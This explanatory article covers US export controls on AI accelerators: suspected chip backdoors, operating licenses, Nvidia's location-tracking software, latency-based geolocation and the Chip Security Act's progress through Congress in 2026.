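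Some buyers suspect that American chips contain hidden controls. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 accelerators had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied it. An operating license described in the contract wouldn't be secret, and outside experts could examine the design. Intel has sold licenses, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions on its processors. But losing an optional function is much less serious than losing the whole chip, and buyers with a choice might prefer a supplier that requires no license.

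Petrie replies that some buyers don't have that choice. A government might allow a manufacturer to sell licensed chips to customers who would otherwise get none. This could appeal to both the manufacturer and those customers, but it would appeal less to customers who can already buy unrestricted chips.

Nvidia has said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It was objecting to built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. An operating license differs because the buyer would know about it and the issuer wouldn't send a shutdown command. But Nvidia would probably object to that too, since someone else could still decide that the owner's chip should stop working.

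Nvidia has been more willing to accept tracking. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking its chips was technically feasible. Later that month, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out its accelerators to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks chips' location and identity, and Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 of them.

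### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have also concentrated on finding smuggled chips. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require tracking technology and left room for further measures, including remote kill switches.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require operating licenses. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's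 site would count. Rehman objects that a customer who knows when an audit is coming can move the evidence first, as with software audits.

A chip with a network connection could show roughly where it is by sending signed replies to messages from servers in known places, which measure how long each reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem much closer. If the replies are too slow to rule out a restricted country, the regulator can treat the chip as suspicious. A disconnected accelerator can't answer these messages, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections.

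Even if a location check showed that a chip had reached a smuggler, the chip would keep running. Investigators could prosecute the seller or block future sales. If the chip needed an operating license, the issuer could also use the result of the check to identify the chip and stop renewing its license.

By November 2026, Republicans in Congress were trying to add chip export restrictions to the defense bill, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress passes that bill every year, so smaller measures often become law as part of it. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

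*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a package of three bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The other two would restrict sales of the most advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

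The package wasn't yet law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an AI safety advocacy group, who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. As of 4 December, congressional leaders were expected to release the text of the defense bill within days.
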